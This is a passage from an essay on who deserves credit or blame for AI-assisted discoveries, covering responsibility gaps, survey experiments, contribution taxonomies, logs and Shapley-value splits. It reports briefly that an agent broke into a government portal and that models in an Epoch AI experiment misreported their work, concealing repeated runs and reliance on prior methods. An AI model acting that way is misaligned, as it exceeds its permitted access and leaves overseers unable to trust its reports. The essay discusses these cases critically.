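The lawyer in *Flycatcher* lost the case by checking a model's citations with tools that could also be wrong about whether a case exists. Relying on Lean or XBOW's validators is different because they don't depend on a language model's judgement. A signer should be free to leave a check to a machine if the machine is reliable at that check and unlikely to repeat the model's errors. Requiring a human to do it by hand could make the result less reliable.

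Biology often has no equivalent of Lean. Anthropic's agents surveyed 1.9 billion protein clusters, and the six people who signed the technical report could not have repeated the search by eye. They can fairly answer for the array of repeats, because they could confirm it was there. If they had also claimed that the data contained nothing else of interest, they would have been vouching for something they couldn't know. They could have followed the bar association's advice on contracts and examined a few hundred randomly chosen clusters that the agents had rejected, to estimate, with a margin of error, how often the agents missed something.

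So a signer can fairly be held responsible for doing the checks that were possible, choosing a sensible method where a full check wasn't, and claiming no more than the checks support. Holding an individual at fault for failing to do the impossible would be unfair, and it would not make anyone safer, since no amount of effort could satisfy the rule. Making a company pay for errors regardless of fault is different, because the company profits from issuing work faster than people can check it, and it can insure against the errors and include the cost in its prices. In Utah's third stage, the physician would answer for the protocol and the sampling, and the company for each prescription.

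Somebody can answer for the decision to publish or use work that is too large to check, even if nobody can answer for every detail. People therefore don't escape all responsibility by producing such work. An engineer who can't verify a bridge design must refuse to seal it, because people will drive over the bridge. A mathematician with a long AI proof that nobody has managed to check can post it with a clear warning, because readers can wait before relying on it. The case of a security researcher who sends volunteers an untested patch falls between these two.

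The professional rules also come with benefits that most discoverers don't get. Lawyers and doctors accept a duty to check in return for a licence that keeps out competitors, fees that pay for the checking, and insurance for the cases they get wrong. The researcher who reported the flaw in the compression library may have none of these, and she has no licence for a court to take away. Journals and bounty programmes can still expect her to test what she submits, since they offer her credit or money. They have less reason to expect the two maintainers, who get neither, to guarantee every AI-written patch they accept.

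## Moral arguments and experiments on praise and blame

Licensed professionals agree in advance to answer for the work they sign. Most people who set a model to work on a discovery have made no such agreement, so it is less obvious that they deserve blame when the result is wrong. It is also unclear how much praise they deserve when it is right.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, thought that learning machines would cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. The argument of Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

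1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. For some of the harm such machines do, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

He adds that people will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

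With ordinary products, control passes to the user along with the instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias describes a lift that fits neither pattern. It learns a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are a normal part of how it works.

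Today's language models mostly do their learning before release, but the second premise still holds for them because nobody can predict every step a model will take in a long task. For example, when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending, the agent broke into an Australian government portal.

The first premise looks too strict. A driver who shuts his eyes for ten seconds doesn't know whom he will hit, but he deserves blame if he hits someone. OpenAI may not have foreseen a break-in at that particular portal, but it could have foreseen that an agent without the usual safeguards might go somewhere it shouldn't. Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls that a different point, but much of what people want to blame companies for is of this kind, and it requires only that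 the companies knew, or should have known, that they were taking an unreasonable risk.

That still leaves cases in which everybody took reasonable care. People can deal with some of these by accepting responsibility beforehand, as Nolla did in Utah when it agreed to insure its AI's decisions. Such an agreement settles who pays and who must explain, though it doesn't make anyone blameworthy. Several parties can also share responsibility, each for the part it controlled, but then each can blame the others. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* describes this diffusion of responsibility as a well-known problem with complex systems.

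Some responsibility gaps do no harm. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society covers the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. Having nobody to blame matters more if the victim gets no compensation or explanation, or if the company has no reason to prevent the next accident. Liability and accountability can deal with those problems even when nobody deserves blame.

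### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, consider good results that no person can claim as an achievement. They judge an achievement by four things: the value of the result, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much effort or other commitment the person put in, and whether the person acted voluntarily. For example, a lottery winner causes her own wealth by buying a ticket, but she hasn't achieved it.

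One of their examples is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Its programmers achieved a great deal by building it, but they were not responsible for its particular winning moves because it had developed its own strategies. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's staff would get credit for their model and for organising the Navier–Stokes search, but not for the proof steps its agents devised.

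Critics doubt that this is a gap. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation may make work less meaningful, but argues that the idea of an achievement gap rests on several ambiguities. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that automation may produce such gaps, from a stronger one. The weak version seems right, but a missing achiever is less serious than a missing culprit, because nobody is wronged when a theorem has no achiever, while the victim of an unexplained accident has a complaint. Automation can also create new achievements, such as turning a model's unreadable proof into mathematics that students can learn.

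### Why blame is easier to earn than praise

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that someone who is reckless or negligent can deserve blame for a bad result without intending it, whereas credit for a good result requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A model reduces the effort and talent that a task needs, but it does not excuse carelessness. Its users may therefore deserve less credit than before for good results and just as much blame for bad ones.

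It makes sense that blame takes less to justify than praise, because everyone owes other people a basic level of care. Drivers are blamed for running a red light, which takes no talent, and get no praise for stopping at one. Praise for a discovery usually implies that the discoverer has an ability or a commitment that most people lack.

Effort alone is a poor measure of what someone deserves. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that an opera might be just as much of an achievement if Mozart could write it with less effort than a lesser composer. A short prompt could also be an achievement if it came from years of thought about which problem was ready to be solved.

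Suppose Anna has no such expertise. She types one line asking a model to prove a famous conjecture, and it returns a correct proof. She confirms the proof with Lean and publishes it with a note about what the model did. Ben types a similar line about another conjecture, gets a proof that looks just as good, and announces it without checking. The proof is wrong, and two research groups waste months building on it.

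Anna's result is valuable and she acted voluntarily, but it took her almost no effort, and her part in causing it was like buying a lottery ticket. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and a thousand people type the same line, about one of them will get the proof, and we learn very little about that person from her success.

*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a study of a physicist who supervised an AI agent writing scientific software, argues that credit should depend on how hard a contribution would be to replace. The agent did most of the work by time, but the physicist made three interventions that no agent in the study could have made, including a redesign of the software. By that test, the physicist deserves most of the credit, and Anna deserves little for the theorem because almost anyone could have typed her line. The test is incomplete, because many human discoverers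 were also replaceable, with rivals about to reach the same result. It works better as a measure of how rare the ability was than of whether someone else would have made the discovery.

Ben deserves blame for announcing an unchecked result, not for the model's mistake. If he had posted the proof with a clear warning, the two groups would bear most of the responsibility for relying on it. If he had used Lean and a rare bug had let the error through, he would still have to correct the paper, but he would deserve no blame.

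Suppose that Anna hadn't checked her proof either. She would have been as careless as Ben, but her proof was correct, so nobody would have complained. Some of the apparent asymmetry comes from luck, because people mostly notice carelessness when it does harm. Anna can also earn some credit by being unusually careful. The asymmetry is large for the discovery itself but smaller for everything the operator did.

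### Who gets credit for Robin's blog post?

Some of the same philosophers then tested whether the public agrees. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,802 people in four countries. Each participant read about Robin, who produced a blog post with an ordinary language model, a personalised model trained on Robin's earlier writing, or no AI, then skimmed the post and published it. The post either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

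The table shows differences in the average rating. Those marked "n.s." were small enough to be chance.

| Country (participants) | Credit: ordinary model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with ordinary | Blame: ordinary model compared with no AI | Blame: personalised compared with ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (448) | −18.5 | +14.3 | +11.4 | +1.8 n.s. |
| US (463) | −24.7 | +17.6 | +5.5 n.s. | −2.7 n.s. |
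| China (603) | −11.8 | +5.1 n.s. | −3.1 n.s. | +5.3 |
| Singapore (288) | No usable data | +17.6 | No usable data | +3.7 n.s. |

Robin received 0.59 to 0.96 standard deviations less credit when using an ordinary model, a medium to large effect in psychology. Using one didn't reduce Robin's blame in any country with usable data, and clearly increased it in Britain. Blame differed between the two kinds of model only in China, and that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to technology.

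These results mostly fit the predicted asymmetry, but AI use did not cause all of it. Participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one even when Robin had used no AI. The researchers caution that credit and blame were rated on separate scales, so comparing them is unreliable. The fall in credit is firmer evidence because it was measured on a single scale.

Robin regained most of the lost credit by using the personalised model. Some participants explained that its output came from Robin's own earlier work. By the same logic, part of the credit for an ordinary model's output should go to the many people whose writing trained it, but participants answered questions only about Robin. On blame, one American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

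### Pay, trust and credit for AI-assisted work

People also pay workers less for using AI. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found this consistently in 13 studies with 4,956 participants, across different tasks and perceptions of the work's quality, and when real gig workers' money was at stake. Two beliefs explained the cuts: that the worker had made less effort, and that the core idea had come from somewhere else. Workers who kept creative control of the main task recovered most of the loss.

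Workers penalise each other too. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when a human resources manager would see how much they had used it. When they acted as managers, they ranked 20 profiles with different levels of accuracy and AI use. They placed some profiles above others that were 10 percentage points more accurate, because the less accurate ones relied less on AI. Even workers who had just been judged this way penalised others for relying on AI.

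Scientists face similar suspicion. Mirończuk describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 American adults judged researchers who delegated part of a project. When the researcher delegated to a language model rather than a doctoral student, participants considered the delegation less acceptable, trusted the researcher less, and expected less accurate results. The participants were not scientists, and they did not know whether the researcher had checked the model's work, which would matter a lot to a journal editor.

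*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers, who gave an AI partner less credit than a human one for equivalent contributions. *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, 2025) asked 602 people about a writer who had received a small, medium or large amount of help with a short novel. The writer's claim to authorship fell as the help increased, whether it came from a person or from AI. But participants gave a human helper a stronger claim than an AI that had done the same amount, so some of the credit a writer loses by using AI goes to no one.

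An AI user's own account of who did what is weak evidence, even if the user is honest. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT tended to claim credit for correct answers and attribute wrong ones to the AI. Asking them to reflect on their decisions reduced this bias. *When No One Owns the Judgment* cites evidence that models influence small decisions more than a project's overall direction, and that users don't always notice this influence.

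People also penalize operators for being honest about using AI. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), people in thirteen experiments trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who said nothing. In another experiment, only about a fifth of the participants who had written with a model mentioned it. If journals want authors to disclose what a model did, they need to reduce the penalty for doing so.

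### From attitudes to fairness

These experiments can't establish what AI users deserve. If a survey found that people gave women less credit than men for the same theorem, nobody should conclude that the women deserved less. Attitudes to AI may also reflect prejudice, and they may change as more people use it. Most of the scenarios are also far from research, and a blog post that somebody skimmed is a poor substitute for a proof that three specialists verified and simplified.

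The experiments are more useful for the reasons they uncover, because we can judge whether those reasons are good. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) links hostility towards AI users to a dislike of unequal effort, since someone with a model can earn the same reward as an unaided rival for less work. That is a fair complaint about an exam meant to compare unaided ability, but a weak reason to give less credit for a discovery, because being hard to prove doesn't make a theorem more useful. The other reason, that the core idea came from somewhere else, is directly relevant to who made the discovery.

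Whether lower pay is fair depends on the agreement. A client who pays by the hour can reasonably pay less when a model shortens the job, as the American Bar Association tells lawyers. A client who agreed to a fixed price for a logo doesn't have that reason to pay less, because the logo is the same either way.

Employers may also have a legitimate reason to prefer people who rely less on AI. If two candidates are equally accurate but one used a model far less, her accuracy is better evidence of her own ability. That evidence helps predict how she would do without the model, but it doesn't measure the worth of her past work.

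### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Blaming the nearest human similarly protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

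In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

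Vasquez was careless, so a person in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault. It was unfair that she took so much of the blame, because companies can predict that people will stop paying attention to a machine when they rarely have to intervene. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* cites accidents with autonomous cars as a warning to scientists who supervise AI, and urges them to stay vigilant. That is good advice, but a laboratory that depends on a bored person's vigilance has designed its checks badly and should share the blame when they fail.

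An institution that tries to avoid a responsibility gap, where nobody can be blamed, may create a moral crumple zone, where one person gets too much of the blame. This can happen if the person it appoints to be responsible can't prevent the harm. Suppose a professor's AI agents write a paper, and the professor asks a new doctoral student to sign and upload it. arXiv's policy would make her fully responsible for the contents. She did sign the paper, but the professor chose the agents, controlled the project and had power over her career.

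When assigning blame, it helps to ask whether the person had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had all three, but a Utah physician who sees only a tenth of an AI's prescriptions lacks the information. Mock jurors judged radiologists harshly for overruling a correct alert, which suggests that ordinary people don't always ask this question.

### Could a model deserve credit or blame?

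Pennock and his co-authors distinguish causing harm from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage but isn't morally responsible, although a parent who should have been watching may be. In their view, moral responsibility requires an agent that understands its duties and is motivated to fulfil them. They see too little evidence that current AI systems meet this condition, since the systems seem to lack consciousness, self-awareness and emotions such as guilt. They note that people repair or replace a failed fuel pump instead of blaming it.

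They acknowledge that this is controversial and that some philosophers would grant current systems a degree of moral agency. Human responsibility depends little on who is right. An employer can be responsible for instructing and supervising an adult employee badly, even if the employee is also to blame. Similarly, a blameworthy model would not excuse the company that released it without adequate safeguards.

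Credit for an idea doesn't seem to require moral agency. A mathematician who proves a theorem only to humiliate a rival gets as much credit as one with better motives. King proposes giving an AI system substantial scientific credit if it produced the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. He treats legal responsibility separately, so a model could deserve credit for a discovery while a person is legally responsible for it.

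*Physics Is All You Need?* sets a higher bar, keeping authorship with the human supervisor until agents can spontaneously question whether the whole approach is right and defend their answers. The agents in that study couldn't do this. After the paper appeared in May 2026, however, a model that was asked to improve some cryptographic constructions instead attacked the assumption behind them. That behavior looks like at least part of the missing ability.

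Much of the disagreement comes from using "credit" to mean both a true statement about where an idea came from and a reward. A model can get credit as the source of an idea whenever the evidence shows that the idea was its own. Rewarding a model is harder to make sense of. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* lists the satisfaction of solving the puzzle, recognition and money as rewards that motivate scientists. Nobody has shown that a model benefits from any of these, so its developer would get most of the benefit. Withholding a reward from the model is still no reason to leave it out of the account of how the discovery happened.

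Pennock and his co-authors would still exclude the model from the author list. If a model does nearly everything and no human qualifies as an author, they want people to contribute more, preferably from the beginning, or at least by auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. Such work is often useful. But Danaher and Nyholm point out that people can't earn extra praise by making a task harder for no good reason. The same applies to adding work just to qualify as an author. Someone who audits a model's discovery deserves credit for the audit, but doesn't become the discoverer.

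## Ways to record and divide contributions

A good record of contributions shows that one person had the idea and another only audited it, which an author list doesn't. Several proposals explain how to keep such a record when a model did part of the work, and some also use it to divide money.

### Roles and delegated tasks

The most established system for recording contributions, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), was designed for people. It lists 14 roles, such as conceptualization, software, validation and writing the original draft, and authors state which roles each of them filled. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the 2024 papers with full text on the Dimensions database used CRediT. Many journals print the roles only as a sentence at the end of the paper, where databases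 can't easily collect them. Crossref, which registers papers' details for publishers, reports in *Schema 5.5 now available* that it has added CRediT roles to its format.

*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) uses CRediT statements from about 117,000 PLOS ONE papers to study how teams divide their work. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, fewer people took part in each task than expected from the earlier trend, and each researcher did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had not worked together before. Language models may be the cause, but CRediT has no role for a model. If a model replaced a colleague who used to help with the analysis, the statement would list one fewer person.

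CRediT's roles are also broad. Conceptualization covers having ideas and setting a project's goals, so Khanna, Putterman and Song could claim it for choosing the spanning-tree problem, even though a model supplied the main ideas. *Rethinking Publication* (2026) objects that CRediT gives no way to tell whether a contribution went beyond what an automated system could have done. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out that CRediT describes whole contributions, not an AI's part in a particular section or paragraph.

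The obvious remedy is to extend CRediT to record what a model did in each role. But the committee that maintains CRediT still uses the 2015 list of roles and says it lacks the resources to revise it.

GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, is organized around the tasks that people hand to a model. An author names the model and ticks tasks such as code generation, data analysis or translation in an online form, which then produces a paragraph for the paper. GAIDeT is in use on a small scale. *Taxonomy of Delegation* (Pinter and Suchikova, 2025), an interview, names three Ukrainian medical journals that have tried it. CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure* adapts the form, and MiKTeX, a distribution of the typesetting system LaTeX, offers an add-on that formats similar declarations.

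Its standard wording suits ordinary assistance better than discoveries by agents. The sample declaration says that the tasks "were delegated to AI tools under full human oversight". Authors can edit this sentence, and they would have to for the session in which Claude found the faster 3SUM algorithm, because the model worked without human input.

A ticked box can also hide how much a task mattered. In Mirończuk's example of a literature search, a model might only gather possible sources for the author to assess, or it might in effect decide which ones count. GAIDeT's creators accept that it depends on honesty, and write in Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT* that it cannot guarantee verification and is not meant to catch anyone out.

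### Identifiers and logs

AICID would give each "AI scientist" a permanent number and a public page listing its model, version, published work and human operator. To register an AI, the operator would have to log in with an ORCID, an identifier that more than 25 million researchers have. An editor who found fabricated data in a paper could then identify the person responsible. The white paper *AICID* mentions Project Rachel, an AI identity that published more than a dozen papers and received an invitation to review for a journal.

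AICID exists only as an early prototype. An operator who wants to hide an AI's role could choose not to register it, and an AICID number doesn't record what the AI did. It is also unclear what counts as one AI scientist, because the white paper lets the operator decide whether a new model needs a new number. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents could have had one number or 10,000. This hardly matters for accountability, since every number would lead to the same operator, but it would matter a lot if anyone divided credit by counting contributors.

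Saved logs of prompts and outputs come closer to showing who had an idea. Many AI tools already keep these logs, but journals rarely see them. Suchikova, one of GAIDeT's creators, opposes requiring authors to submit them. A project can involve hundreds of prompts, and even a full set won't reproduce an output without the same model version and settings. Logs may also contain unpublished data or commercial secrets.

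She is right about reproduction, but in a dispute over credit, an investigator only has to check where a molecule first appears in the log to find out whether the chemist or the model proposed it first.

Privacy is a better objection. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests a partial answer, publishing a hash of the prompt and the result. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can practically recover the file from it. A researcher could publish the hash immediately and show the file only if a dispute arose. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had done this with their drafts, they could have proved what they had on 15 August without revealing it. They still could not have shown whether the drafts reached OpenAI's model.

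A hash also doesn't prove that a log is complete. The researcher could get an idea from one model and type it into another as her own, then save only the second conversation. The developer's copy would be harder for her to alter, but the developer may be competing with her for the credit. A journal or university could hold sealed logs from both sides and open them only in a dispute, which would also reduce the work of reading them.

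### Why a model's own account isn't enough

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows why a model's own summary of who did what can't serve as the record, even though asking for one would take much less work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for training AI. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen. After adjustments for slower training and for improvements that shouldn't count, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

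The models' write-ups made both results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5's transcript describes the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed they had relied on it.

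The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, scored higher by rebuilding part of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched the code for that name. Anyone who relied on the account would have credited Astra with an idea that belonged to SDPO's inventors.

This was one task and a handful of models, so we can't tell from it how often such accounts mislead. People exaggerate their own part too. But the researchers found the omissions by checking the work and the transcripts, so a model's summary is best used as a guide to the log. The searches, opened files and completed runs in the log are better evidence than the model's explanations of why it did something.

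### Royalties for earlier ideas

*Agentic Economies* also proposes using logs to pay people. Software would record each time an agent retrieved or built on an earlier idea, and these links would form a network. If a product later made money, a program could send part of it back along the links. To decide which ideas matter most, the paper suggests a measure like PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a link more weight if it comes from an important page. Investors could buy shares in an idea's future rewards, so that its originator wouldn't have to wait decades to be paid. Some online groups already fund early biomedical research by selling tokens that represent rights in it, but the wider scheme is only a proposal.

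A link shows that an agent opened a paper but not whether the agent needed it. Ideas that a model absorbed in training leave no link. A log could show OpenAI's agents opening Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, but if Mestre's drafts had somehow reached Claude through training, the network would not record it.

Royalties would also give people a reason to register huge numbers of low-effort ideas, hoping that somebody later builds on one. The paper proposes deposits that cheats would forfeit, but concedes that deposits favour wealthy institutions. A payment program also cannot verify whether a laboratory experiment worked, so it has to rely on the instruments or on whoever reports the result.

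### Dividing by marginal contribution

Even a complete record doesn't say how large each share should be. The best-known formula comes from the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. Imagine the contributors joining a project one at a time, each receiving whatever value they add on arrival. The amount depends on the order, so the Shapley value is each contributor's average over all possible orders:

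φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is contributor i's share and n is the number of contributors. S is a group that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the value the group could produce by itself. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is the value i adds by joining them.

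Suppose neither a researcher nor a model can produce anything alone, but together they produce a finding worth 100. Whoever joins second adds the whole 100. Each joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets an average credit of 50.

Now add a second model that could do the same job equally well. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Who adds the 100 |
|---|---|
| Researcher, model A, model B | Model A |
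| Researcher, model B, model A | Model B |
| Model A, researcher, model B | Researcher |
| Model A, model B, researcher | Researcher |
| Model B, researcher, model A | Researcher |
| Model B, model A, researcher | Researcher |

The researcher adds the 100 in four of the six orders and gets 66.7. Each model adds it in one order and gets 16.7. If a second, interchangeable researcher joins instead of a second model, the single model gets 66.7 and each researcher gets 16.7.

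The original researcher does the same work in all three cases. Her share starts at 50, but it rises to 66.7 if another company releases a model and falls to 16.7 if a colleague could have done her job instead. Model B gets 16.7 even if nobody runs it, because the formula counts what it could have added. With nine interchangeable models, the researcher would get 90.

The formula gives larger shares to scarcer contributions. This sometimes matches merit, as when a skill is rare because it takes years to learn. But a company can also make its best model scarce by keeping it private, and the formula would reward the company for doing so.

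One could count only the people and models that took part. The formula would then again give the researcher and the model 50 each, because the finding needed both of them. This split would not measure merit well either, since it would be the same whether she typed one line or worked for a year.

### Objections to calculated shares

A developer could also manipulate the calculation. If it splits its model into a planning agent and a coding agent, and the finding needs both, there are three necessary contributors who get 33.3 each, and the developer's share rises from 50 to 66.7. One remedy is to treat everything a company runs as a single contributor, which would be easier with identifiers linked to operators. Companies could still divide the work among partners, so someone would have to investigate.

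The amount of work required is a harder problem, because twenty contributors can form more than a million different groups and the formula needs a value for each. A computer can estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which contributors could join, but someone still has to work out what each group would have produced. An outsider can rerun a model without a particular hint, as in the tests suggested for Anthropic's enzyme search, but a mathematician who already knows the answer can't repeat the work without that knowledge.

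For most papers, a plain statement of who had the main idea would be more useful than a percentage. Such statements can also be limited to cases where they matter. Mirończuk describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini to require disclosure only when AI use is intentional and substantial, which would exempt using AI to suggest a phrase.

A model doesn't need to be able to own its 50 if the number only describes how the finding came about. Any money has to go to a person or an organisation, and an existing contract may settle which one. A researcher who rents a public model has already paid the developer, so it seems fair for her to keep the model's part of the reward, as long as she doesn't claim its ideas as hers. If nobody has a good claim, the money could support basic research. *Agentic Economies* proposes something similar for a small part of commercial licence fees.

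The calculation does not work well for earlier authors. If the researcher and the model both relied on a published method, its inventor is a third necessary contributor and each share falls to 33.3. The inventor relied on other people too, and with 100 necessary contributors each share would be 1. A scheme could pay only for close and recent sources and cite the rest. Borderline cases would be decided arbitrarily, but the scheme would be workable, like the fixed length of a patent.

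The logs won't show sources that a model absorbed in training, so the operator could search the literature for the same idea before publishing, as referees and patent examiners do. That search would find a student's old blog post about a missing length check, if it was still online, but not private drafts.
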